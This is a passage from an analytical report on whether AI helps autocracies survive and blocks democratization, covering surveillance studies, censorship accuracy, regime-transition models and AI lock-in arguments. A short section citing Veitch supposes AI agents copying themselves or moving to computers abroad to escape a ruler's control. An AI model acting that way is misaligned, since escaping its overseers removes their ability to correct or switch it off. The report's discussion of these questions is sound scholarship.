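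The effect of surveillance may also weaken with time. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another. As people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking a rule, they become less careful. If protesters do the same, evidence from the first years after police install a system would overstate its lasting effect. But protesters may stay careful, because misjudging the risk can send them to prison.

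### Do autocracies with more digital repression last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) addressed survival directly by comparing dictatorships around the world. It used Digital Society Project data to measure digital repression, which includes censorship, internet shutdowns, online disinformation and AI surveillance. More dictatorships were using these methods than ever before, and those that used them more had a lower risk of protest.

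Dictatorships that relied more on digital repression also seemed to last somewhat longer, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction says that digital repression and durable dictatorship "go hand in hand", but its more cautious abstract is a better guide to this result. Frantz and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether digital repression caused the longer survival.

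Confusing cause and effect could bias the results in either direction. Rulers who fear an uprising may censor and monitor more, which would make digital repression look less effective than it is. Rich and secure governments can afford better technology, which would make digital repression look more effective than it is. The measure also combines very different tools. An internet shutdown requires little more than control over the telephone companies, while predicting who will protest requires data, software and trained staff.

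Frantz and colleagues found that governments using more digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. They conclude that new tools make the old ones more effective rather than replacing them. Xu also found that arrests rose with surveillance. These studies count against the idea that AI has so far allowed autocrats to rule more gently, although a ruler with far better technology might still do so.

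### The advantage of holding the records

Citizens can use AI too, but Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, argue that it favors rulers because of what they call technology complementarity. Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more useful. Face-matching software, for example, is much more useful to a government that holds everyone's identity photographs than to activists who don't.

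In a simplified example, a government has records on 50 million people and a civic group has records on 50,000 supporters. Software that finds one useful lead in every 10,000 records gives the government 5,000 leads and the group 5. If better software finds twice as many, the government has 10,000 and the group has 10, so the gap grows from 4,995 to 9,990. More generally, if both sides have AI of the same quality, A, and each side's capability is A times the amount of its data, D, the government's advantage is A × (D<sub>government</sub> − D<sub>citizens</sub>), which grows as AI improves as long as the government has more data.

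The conclusion depends on rulers having better data. Some autocracies keep poor records, and their police, tax and health agencies don't share information. Citizens also know things the government doesn't, such as which of their neighbors they can trust. The argument is strongest for a well-organized state such as China and weaker for a government that doesn't know who lives in its capital.

Chu and colleagues also tested their argument statistically and report that advances in AI and in information and communication technology have hindered democracy in many countries over the past ten years. Chehoudi, in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, used data from 2010 to 2023 on 72 countries that had published national AI strategies and similarly found that more AI development went together with less democracy. The method, two-way fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time and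 removes changes that affected all the countries in the same year, so a worldwide decline in democracy that coincided with the growth of AI can't explain the result.

But the method can't rule out causes that vary by country and over time. A leader might weaken the courts and the press for reasons unrelated to AI while spending heavily on technology. AI development would then rise as democracy fell, even if neither affected the other. Chehoudi's sample also leaves out countries without a national AI strategy, which may include many poorer autocracies.

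Even if AI caused the decline, we could learn little about foreclosure from these results. A democracy score can fall because a democracy is getting worse or an autocracy is becoming harsher, and neither is the same as an autocracy failing to democratize. Chu and colleagues present their analysis partly as explaining recent trouble in fragile democracies. Their evidence also covers information technology in general, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from AI.

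### Uprisings under surveillance

China has one of the most advanced surveillance systems in the world, yet its people continue to protest. Incidents of public dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising, according to PRIO. Many protests are about unpaid wages, seized land, pollution or local corruption.

This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues' finding. If a housing crisis would have raised the number of protests from 1,000 to 2,000, but surveillance prevented 500 of them, the number would still have risen by half. Most of these protests also don't immediately threaten the regime, since people who want their wages paid are asking the government for help rather than trying to replace it.

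The protests of November 2022 were more threatening to the government. After months of growing anger over COVID-19 lockdowns, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. Some protesters directly criticized the national leadership and the political system. Police and censors had failed to stop the protests from spreading between cities. Within weeks the government dropped most of its lockdown policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power and allowed no democratic reform.

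Other recent uprisings had different results.

| Uprising | Government's digital controls | Did the government fall? | Did democracy follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Mass surveillance and censorship | No | No |
| Iran, 2019, 2022 and 2025–26 | Online monitoring and internet shutdowns | No | No |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Internet shutdown | Yes | Unclear until V-Dem rates the country for 2026 |
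| Nepal, 2025 | Ban on major social media platforms | Yes | Does not apply, because Nepal already had competitive elections |

Iran's government has faced repeated nationwide protests despite monitoring its people closely. Frantz and colleagues describe how it cut off the internet nationwide during protests in November 2019. Protests spread again in 2022, after Mahsa Amini died in morality police custody, and in the winter of 2025–26, because of an economic crisis. Security forces killed thousands of people in that last wave. Surveillance didn't prevent the crowds from forming, and the government survived them because its forces were willing to shoot protesters.

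In Bangladesh, too, police killed hundreds of protesters and the government cut off the internet. But the army would not keep enforcing the curfew, and Sheikh Hasina fled. The behavior of the security forces seems to explain the different outcomes in Iran and Bangladesh more than the quality of either government's technology does.

Nepal is a weak test of whether AI helps autocracies survive. Its government blocked the main social media platforms in September 2025, and young people already angry about corruption protested. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. The ban was a crude measure that helped provoke the protests, so the case provides little evidence about advanced surveillance. Nepal was also not an autocracy by this report's definition, so the fall of its government was not a democratic transition.

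These cases show that mass protest can happen despite surveillance. But we can't tell from them whether surveillance makes it rarer, because the table would not include an uprising that police prevented at the planning stage.

### Language models and newer police systems

Beraja and colleagues' records of unrest end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made large language models widely known. Earlier censorship software relied heavily on lists of banned words and images, which people could evade with puns and euphemisms. A language model can classify a message by its meaning and summarize thousands of conversations for an officer who would otherwise have to read them. PRIO similarly says that AI increases the speed and scale of digital control and automates decisions that once required human judgment.

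These abilities should make censorship cheaper and more precise, but it is unclear how much they would reduce protest. In 2022, Chinese censors removed posts quickly, but people still learned of the protests, partly by word of mouth. PRIO also points out that removing a post can alert people that something important happened. A better model would remove posts sooner but do little to stop people from spreading news in person, such as in a dormitory.

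Recent work on AI policing shows more about how the systems operate than about their political effects. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from conception to current use. Two are in autocracies: the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which combines data from many sources to flag people for investigation, and Sfera, a facial-recognition system on the Moscow metro. The other four are in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel.

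Sania and colleagues found that authorities had combined administrative records and used them for law enforcement and political punishment. This supports the factual basis of Chu and colleagues' argument that rulers benefit from AI because they hold the records. Sania and colleagues also found that rules requiring a person to check a system's output often had little effect because users did not follow them.

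However, Sania and colleagues found such features in both democracies and autocracies, in differing combinations, so the features alone can't explain why an autocracy survives. They also selected only systems with enough public documentation in English, which probably excludes some of the most secretive ones. Their study describes how governments could use AI to repress people but was not designed to measure whether doing so keeps rulers in power.

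### Buying surveillance from abroad

An autocrat doesn't need a domestic AI industry to use these tools. By 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and Israeli companies had reportedly sold spying software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. These tools also need fewer people than older methods of surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to figures that Frantz and colleagues cite, and few governments could build an organization that large. Today a government can buy equipment and train a small group of officials to use it.

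Domestic repression in China may have helped to create this export industry. Beraja and colleagues found that companies became roughly three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, they had also produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. One possible reason is that the contracts gave them access to large amounts of police data. Exports were still uncommon, with 176 deals among 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

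Imported technology also seems to change how governments behave. Huawei carried out at least 153 digital projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Comparisons with countries that received no such projects suggest that the projects increased digital repression in autocracies, with little sign of the same effect in democracies. A likely reason is that autocrats have more to fear from protest and fewer courts or journalists to restrain them.

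PRIO's researchers think imported surveillance systems may make the greatest difference in semi-democratic countries that are becoming more autocratic. China already had neighborhood committees, local party officials and a large police force before it added AI. Many other governments had nothing comparable, and a ready-made system could let them monitor people without first building such a network. If that is right, the average effect on democratization could be larger outside China than within it, because an opposition has a better chance of winning power in an electoral autocracy with weak security services.

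Installing an AI surveillance system is much easier than using it well. Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that equipment achieves little without the right software. The software needs accurate records, and someone has to act on its warnings. A government may gain very little if it can't maintain its cameras or if its police sell information to the opposition.

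### From fewer protests to fewer transitions

None of these results can be used directly in the loss formula as c, the share of democratic transitions that AI prevents. If AI reduced protests by a quarter, it might prevent far more or far less than a quarter of transitions. Facial recognition may work well against a dozen people outside a county office and fail against a million in the capital. But large movements often grow out of small ones, so stopping the small ones could prevent an uprising years later.

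Many autocracies that fall give way to another autocracy, so longer survival also doesn't necessarily mean foreclosed democratization. The rate of democratization is itself hard to measure because transitions to democracy are so rare. Suppose that 45 of 90 autocracies use AI heavily, and that each of the 90 would have a 1 percent chance per year of democratizing without it. If AI halves that chance for the heavy users, we would expect two or three transitions among them over ten years, and four or five among the others. But in about a quarter of such decades, the heavy users would have at least as many transitions as the others by chance. Detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take roughly a century of data. Frantz and colleagues' statistically insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that digital repression has no effect on survival.

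A complete halt to democratization would be noticeable much sooner. If AI had no effect, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that none of the 45 heavy users would democratize in seven years. Even then, it would be hard to know whether AI was responsible, because countries such as China and the Gulf monarchies had already gone decades without democratizing before they bought facial recognition.

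The tools in these studies are also much weaker than those the foreclosure argument is about. Facial recognition in the 2010s helped police find people, but it did not replace soldiers or make a country's workers unnecessary. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step towards automated policing, but those departments still needed officers to make arrests.

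## Could AI weaken autocracies instead?

Some scholars expect AI to make autocrats no safer, or even less safe. Rulers may learn less about their citizens than they think, arrest the wrong people, and come to depend on suppliers and machines they can't control. Their opponents will have AI too. If these arguments are right, c in the loss formula (the share of transitions that AI prevents) could be close to zero, or even negative if AI causes transitions that would not otherwise have happened.

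### What frightened people tell a ruler

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argued that no dictator can use force or bribery to learn whether people admire him or only pretend to. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argued that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid, because people tell him less the more they fear him.

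This seems to be true only of some dictators. As Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, point out, repression hides discontent but also makes it cheaper to crush. In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. If he is popular, the public always appears to support him. If he is unpopular, it still appears to support him with probability q, which rises with repression. When both sides see apparent support, they put the chance that he really is popular at

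p / (p + (1 − p)q),

where p is the chance they gave it beforehand. The ruler can then pay to mobilize his security forces, which guarantees his survival. If he doesn't, the opposition may challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

Suppose p is 40 percent, and the opposition will challenge the ruler only if it puts his chance of being popular below 70 percent. In a mild autocracy where q is 10 percent, apparent support raises that chance to 87 percent, so the opposition doesn't challenge him and he needn't mobilize his forces. If q is 50 percent, apparent support raises the chance to only 57 percent, so the opposition will challenge him. He must either pay for forces he may not need or go without them and lose power 43 percent of the time. In a very repressive state where q is 90 percent, apparent support is almost no evidence that he is popular, but he already pays his security forces,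 so he mobilizes them every time and survives.

Gehlbach and colleagues don't discuss AI, but in their model it could help a ruler in two ways. With software that measured private opinion, he would know when to mobilize. With cheap automated policing, he could mobilize all the time and would no longer need to know what people think. So even if AI never solves the dictator's information problem, it could make the problem matter much less.

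In the model, some autocrats also have a reason to keep holding elections they could lose. A ruler who wins an election that he rigged but could still have lost persuades the opposition that he may really be popular. In the example where q is 50 percent, the best such election would raise the ruler's chance of surviving without mobilization from 57 to 82 percent. A private AI estimate of his popularity could not replace the election, because his opponents would have no reason to believe what he announced.

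### Slogans the censor has never seen

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that concentrating information in one place, which handicapped twentieth-century dictators, would become an advantage with AI. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell summarizes their argument that officials falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that software trained on false figures produces false results. Machine learning can also reinforce its own errors. If software sends police to a district because of past arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction. Autocracies have fewer critics who can point this out. Farrell admits that the claims in the 2022 essay were plausible but untested.

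In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, political scientist Eddie Yang reports that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially in a political crisis. He tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, using a Chinese company's software for assessing political sensitivity. People who censor themselves give the software few examples of what they will say once they stop. Such self-censorship is common. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 percent of 523 Chinese social media users admitted to at least some self-censorship.

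Adding more posts from Chinese platforms hardly improved the software, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about this remedy. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he argues that the coded language people use inside China differs too much from what people write abroad. He also notes that human censors still make the final decision on ambiguous posts.

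Yang's experiment is good evidence that censors will be slow to recognize new slogans, but weaker evidence that rulers will misjudge the public mood, because a government can tell that people in a province are angry without understanding every joke. Farrell notes that autocracies also run secret opinion polls and petition systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China's government uses the internet to stay informed while preventing people from using it to organize.

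To be useful to a ruler, AI also only has to be more accurate than informers, who may invent accusations or protect their friends. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that machines could reduce a government's reliance on people whose incentives differ from its own. Records of people's spending and movement are harder to fake than public displays of support.

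AI will therefore probably help a ruler understand ordinary discontent, but help him less in a sudden crisis, when he needs it most. The software's findings also have to reach him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. Such subordinates might also adjust the software to produce good news.

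### A hundred innocent people for each organizer

Any system that labels people as threats needs a threshold, and lowering it so that police miss fewer real opponents (false negatives) also leads them to arrest more innocent people (false positives). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no improvement in AI will free autocrats from this tradeoff, because real opponents are so rare.

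Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million people in a city are organizing against the government, and that software correctly classifies 99 percent of organizers and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 organizers, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990 people, or about 100 for each organizer it flags.

| Accuracy | Organizers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per organizer flagged |
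|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 99,990 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9,999 | 10 |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. They are right that the errors never reach zero, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate cuts the number of innocent people flagged by nine-tenths. Police can also check the people flagged before arresting anyone. If a second, independent check is also 99 percent accurate, about 980 organizers and 1,000 innocent people remain. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checks create a bottleneck, but in this example about a hundred officers could finish in a year if they spent two hours on each person. The bottleneck would be much worse if the software produced a new list every week, or if the second check relied on the same misleading data as the first.

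#### Would a ruthless ruler care?

A ruler might skip the checks and detain everyone on the list. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid a single false negative, even to the point of mass internment. In the example, such a ruler would lock up 1 percent of the city to catch 99 percent of the organizers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian object that people learn from wrongful arrests that obedience won't keep them safe. But at this level of accuracy, not organizing still cuts a person's chance of arrest from 99 percent to 1 percent. Fear of arrest therefore remains a strong reason not to organize, even though nearly all the prisoners are innocent.

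Resentment is a bigger problem, even for a ruler who is indifferent to injustice, because so many people could see it. If each innocent prisoner has twenty close friends and relatives, up to 2 million people in the city could know someone whom the police wrongly detained. Pan expects little backlash if the only effect of surveillance most people notice is less street crime, but more backlash once it disrupts many people's daily lives. Roberts adds that more accurate systems might provoke less backlash and so strengthen surveillance.

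A ruler can also use milder punishments than arrest. When depositors planned to protest during a rural banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned their COVID-19 health codes red so that they couldn't travel. This required no prison cells, but it became a scandal when people found out.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the dilemma is the sudden end of China's zero-COVID policy after the protests of November 2022. They call such cycles of tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash". But lockdowns confined whole neighborhoods on purpose, so most of the anger was about the policy rather than software flagging the wrong people. The government detained some protesters afterwards and kept power, so the case is better evidence that controls can provoke protest than that they endanger a regime.

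Their argument about false negatives is stronger. Organizers learn what the software looks for and avoid it by leaving phones at home, wearing masks or meeting in person. If this cut the share of organizers flagged from 99 to 50 percent, 500 would stay free, and police would have about 200 innocent suspects for every organizer on their list. People may also lose their fear once they see the system fail. In Iran, women kept defying the dress code after the government installed AI cameras to enforce it. But a regime can survive such failures if its forces are willing to shoot people. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the death toll in Iran's uprising last winter may have passed thirty thousand.

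### Machines a ruler can't punish

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI would free autocrats from human subordinates who refuse to carry out the cruelest orders. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that autocrats would also lose the tools they use to control officials. Promotions, patriotism and the threat of prison don't work on an AI agent, a program that pursues tasks with little human direction. Such an agent might also copy itself or move to computers abroad. Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

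Veitch offers no measurements, and a ruler can control an AI system without punishing it, by testing it, restricting what it can reach, or switching it off. These controls become inadequate if the system can evade them, or if the state relies on AI so heavily that switching it off would leave the ruler defenseless. Even then, power would pass to the engineers who understand the system, to a foreign supplier, or to the machines, and none of these outcomes would let citizens choose their government.

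Reliance on foreign suppliers is a more immediate weakness. As Pan notes, China could reserve its models for domestic use, and American companies could cut off foreign governments that rent theirs. But this leverage helps democracy only if the supplier wants democracy, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to demand fair elections from its customers. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone run them on their own computers. Suppliers can't take back a model that a government has already downloaded, although the government may still need foreign chips and repairs.

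Veitch also predicts that automation will leave authoritarian states with more "redundant and disaffected citizens", which is dangerous for governments that justify their rule by economic growth. The same automation would make strikes less effective, as Garfinkel argued, but unemployed people can still join mass protests and have more time to do so.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can threaten revolt at any time may settle for payments instead of the right to vote. A rich autocracy could afford these payments, but a poor one might not be able to, so it would probably be less stable. Even there, an officer who promised jobs could take power as easily as a democratic opposition could.

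### AI for the opposition

China's government has suppressed most independent organizations over the past 15 to 20 years, and Roberts suggests that AI could do some of their work. One activist could use it to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, or for evidence to use in court against local officials.

Smaller groups are also harder to find. In the earlier example, twenty people planning a protest under AI surveillance had less than a 3 percent chance of all staying hidden. If AI did enough of the work that five people could plan the protest, the chance would be about 40 percent. AI can replace the people who do research and write leaflets, but the protest would still need a crowd.

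Translation software can help activists follow foreign news and reach journalists abroad, especially if they speak a language that few outsiders know. It also lets police read messages in that language without hiring anyone who speaks it. A language model could help activists organize secretly by inventing code words faster than censors could learn them, but supporters would have to learn them too, and a code that reaches a million supporters will also reach the police. Encryption protects the contents of messages better than code words do, but it can't protect a group from an informer.

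Law has more faith in human inventiveness, such as protesters' use of blank sheets of paper in 2022. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to criticize the government in plain language, so that censors can't collect examples of coded speech. Yang's results suggest that plain criticism helps the censors too, since uncensored posts from abroad improved the software.

Activists also have trouble getting AI they can trust. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Chinese rules in practice require companies to keep politically sensitive data out of training and to filter their models' output. When Pan asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation after Mao Zedong came up.

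A skilled user can download a Chinese model and retrain it to answer forbidden questions, but would also have to supply any facts missing from its training. The best American models mostly run on their makers' servers, so activists who use them have to send their plans to a foreign company that could raise its prices or withdraw access. By blocking ChatGPT, China also steers most people towards domestic models.

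The state usually has more computing power, more staff and better records than its opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are fairly optimistic about resistance, concede that this imbalance is a central obstacle. Using AI to produce more text won't overcome it, because, as Pan points out, people's attention is still limited. If both sides can produce a million articles, a government that controls the main platforms still strongly influences which ones people see.

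Exposing wrongdoing doesn't always weaken a ruler, either. Evidence of local corruption may help the central government discipline its officials. Evidence of a stolen election is more threatening, but it may not be enough to remove a ruler. In Venezuela's 2024 election, opposition volunteers collected and published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines, which showed that their candidate had won. The security forces stood by Nicolás Maduro, and he took office for another term. AI could help people collect and check such records faster, but security forces could still ignore them.

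### More collapses or more democracies?

The transition rate is the chance per year that an autocracy falls, multiplied by the share of falls that lead to democracy. Suppose AI raises the first from 3 to 4 percent but lowers the second from 45 to 30 percent, because more of the falls are violent or come from rivals inside the regime. The transition rate would then drop from 1.35 to 1.2 percent, even though autocracies had become less stable. (These figures are illustrative.)

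AI has the best chance of raising the transition rate by helping the opposition document fraud and organize peaceful campaigns. This is most useful in electoral autocracies, where the opposition already has parties and candidates who could take office. The effect is probably modest because the state can use the same tools, but it could matter in a close election under a poorly organized government.

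AI could also raise the rate of democratization by making a ruler so overconfident that he holds a vote and loses it, as Pinochet did. But overconfidence could instead lead him into a war or let a crisis grow until the regime collapses, and the successor would often be another autocrat. Wrongful arrests also have mixed effects. They may bring ordinary people into a broad, peaceful movement that soldiers are unwilling to attack, but if the soldiers shoot, the likely result is a massacre or a civil war.

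Dependence on AI would mostly make autocracies less stable without making them more likely to democratize. Engineers or officers who gained control of the systems could remove a ruler and keep his powers for themselves, and angry unemployed people might support them. The main exception would be if a supplier based in a democracy refused to continue service without a fair election.

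## Could AI freeze today's regime map for good?

A regime map shows which countries are democracies and which are autocracies at a given date. V-Dem's map for the end of 2025 has 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. To freeze it, AI would have to stop autocracies from becoming democracies and stop democracies from breaking down.

The tools that could block democratization would not obviously protect democracy, because an elected president who wants to rule for life can use them too. AI could therefore stop autocracies from democratizing while democracies could still become autocracies, perhaps more easily than before.

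A complete freeze would also require far more stability than exists today. For an even chance that none of the 179 countries changes regime type in a century, each country's yearly chance of changing would have to be about 1 in 26,000. That chance is now roughly 1 to 2 percent, so it would have to fall by a factor of 250 to 500.

### A model with two kinds of country

In a simple model, a fraction r of autocracies become democracies each year (the transition rate), and a fraction b of democracies become autocracies (the breakdown rate). If S is the share of countries that are democracies, it changes each year by

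r(1 − S) − bS.

The share stops changing when the flows in both directions are equal, which happens when

S = r / (r + b).

With a transition rate of 2 percent and a breakdown rate of 1 percent, two-thirds of countries are democracies in the long run. Countries still change type after that, but the share of democracies stays the same because 2 percent of the autocratic third is as many countries as 1 percent of the democratic two-thirds.

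If AI cuts the transition rate to 0.2 percent, the long-run share of democracies falls to 17 percent. If it cuts the rate to zero, every breakdown is permanent and the share falls towards zero. It would drop from 49 percent today to about 29 percent in fifty years and 18 percent in a hundred.

| Transition rate per year | Breakdown rate per year | Democracies after 50 years | Democracies in the long run |
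|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 34% | 17% |
| 0% | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 37% | 33% |
| 0% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 49% | 49% |

A breakdown rate of 1 percent a year is optimistic, since about 2 percent of democracies have broken down each year recently. If that 2 percent rate continued and 1 to 2 percent of autocracies became democracies each year, between a third and a half of countries would be democracies in the long run, even without AI.

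The one-way slide would be worse than a freeze because it would also affect people who live in democracies today. In the last 30 years, democracy has returned fairly quickly in about half of the countries where it broke down. Those recoveries are transitions from autocracy, so if AI stopped all such transitions, a country that elected one would-be autocrat could lose democracy for good.

The model treats all countries as identical and keeps the rates constant. Its most serious simplification is to assume that countries don't influence one another. In reality, a revolution or coup in one country makes others more likely nearby, as Randahl's simulation assumes, and democracies can pressure autocracies.

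To see how much this could matter, take the opposite extreme. Suppose autocracies democratize only under the influence of existing democracies, at a rate of k × S, and democracies break down only under the influence of autocracies, at a rate of m × (1 − S). The share of democracies then changes each year by

(k − m) × S × (1 − S).

If k is 4 percent and m is 2 percent, the rates today are about 2 and 1 percent, as in the first row of the table. But the share of democracies keeps rising towards 100 percent instead of settling at 67. If AI cuts k by slightly more than half, the share falls towards zero, whereas in the simpler model the same cut would leave about half of all countries democratic. Real influence between countries is surely weaker than this. Still, if AI entrenched the rulers of a few influential autocracies, it could reduce democratization in countries whose own governments hardly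 use AI.

### Bremmer's curve

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. About two decades ago he drew a "J-curve", which plots countries' stability against their openness. Tightly closed autocracies are fairly stable, mature democracies are more stable still, and countries in between are the most likely to break down under stress. A closed country that opens up therefore has to pass through an unstable middle stage, which gives its rulers a reason not to start.

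In an essay in Nepali Times, Bremmer argues that technology changes the shape of this curve. The early internet gave citizens more information and helped open systems, but later technology favored whoever held the most data. As AI spreads, he expects the J to flatten into a shallow U, with very closed and very open societies both becoming more fragile. He thinks the curve could then reverse once a few governments or companies control the best models, and closed systems would become the most stable.

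In the two-state model, the U would mean higher rates of both transition and breakdown. The reversed curve would mean fewer transitions but more breakdowns, so Bremmer's prediction is closer to the one-way slide than to a freeze. His curve also suggests that if AI makes closed rule safer, the governments of electoral autocracies, which lie in the unstable middle, will have more reason to stop holding elections they might lose.

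Bremmer offers no measurements, and his examples are weak evidence about AI. He points to Hungary and Turkey, whose governments muzzled the press and politicized the courts, and to Xi Jinping's consolidation of power in China, but those leaders relied mostly on old methods such as friendly judges and party discipline. Bremmer also thinks the outcome is avoidable if decentralized, open-source models win out. He mentions Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building such a model on DeepSeek, which comes from autocratic China. But he thinks closed models have the momentum.

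### How a regime could last for millions of years

Even a very low transition rate would not make autocracy permanent. If a regime has a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year, it is more likely than not to fall within 700 years. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep lowering that chance.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that such permanence is possible. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is that this is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

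They first explain how an institution could preserve its goals. A written constitution records only a small part of what its founders thought, so later officials have to guess how the founders would have judged a new problem. An AGI could learn the founders' aims in much more detail and answer questions about them centuries later. To guard against data decay, the institution would keep several copies and use the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the data, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. Keeping the copies in different places also protects them from fires and earthquakes.

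The institution then needs workers who will stick to those goals. Human soldiers and officials also care about their own safety and status, so AI systems would do all the essential work. Engineers could test these systems in thousands of simulated situations, including staged chances to rebel, and inspect their internal reasoning. A system that keeps learning might still drift from its original goals. To guard against this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system before any important decision, brief them in different ways and have them discuss what to do. It could also keep its systems away from ideas that might change their goals, which at the extreme would mean halting philosophy and technological progress.

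Finnveden and his coauthors are less sure that an institution could prevent drift from within than that it could preserve information. They can't rule out every source of drift, and no one has yet worked out how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift.

Finally, the institution must not be overthrown from outside. Natural disasters are a small threat, since AI systems with their own power supply could survive even an asteroid impact that darkened the sky for years. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI system to watch every person. When they wrote, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching all 1.4 billion people in China that way would have cost about $120 trillion a year,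 roughly what the whole world produces. But they note that the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $1.2 trillion a year. They also think a regime with a loyal automated army would need much less surveillance.

The argument is convincing about what a world government with AGI could do, if engineers can make AI loyal. It applies much less well to a frozen regime map, because it depends on an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. At most one of the world's 92 autocracies and 87 democracies could be in that position, and the others would have to survive alongside it for the map to stay frozen.

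### One country among many

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a government could use AGI to enforce a constitution within its own borders (*Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought, 2025). But the arrangement would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of world power.

A lasting share of power could come from what scholars of international relations call defense-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. MacAskill suggests that such an advantage could become permanent if it remained after people had invented every important technology. His main example is star systems, which might be almost impossible to conquer because they are so far apart. Countries that share a continent are much easier to attack. Nuclear weapons already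 protect China, Russia and North Korea from invasion, but most autocracies don't have them.

Governments could also freeze the map by agreement. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems would enforce, where each side could check that the other's military AI was bound by the terms. Two blocs might promise never to interfere in each other's politics, or several autocrats might promise to rescue one another from revolutions. Such promises have usually lasted only as long as the interests behind them. Russia sent an army to save the Austrian monarchy from Hungarian rebels in 1849, but within a few years Austria sided against Russia in the Crimean War. An AI-enforced treaty would be much harder to abandon, but rulers would have to give up the freedom to break their promises, which they have always valued.

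A regime would not need all of these protections at the start. It might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one. Its chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total more than ten thousand years, is about 35 percent. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

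Those results depend on the assumption that each success makes the next period safer. Past rulers also used their power to gain more power, yet all of the older regimes eventually fell. MacAskill answers that those rulers lacked the technology to prevent it. They died, they couldn't determine what the next generation would believe, and new inventions kept upsetting their plans. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

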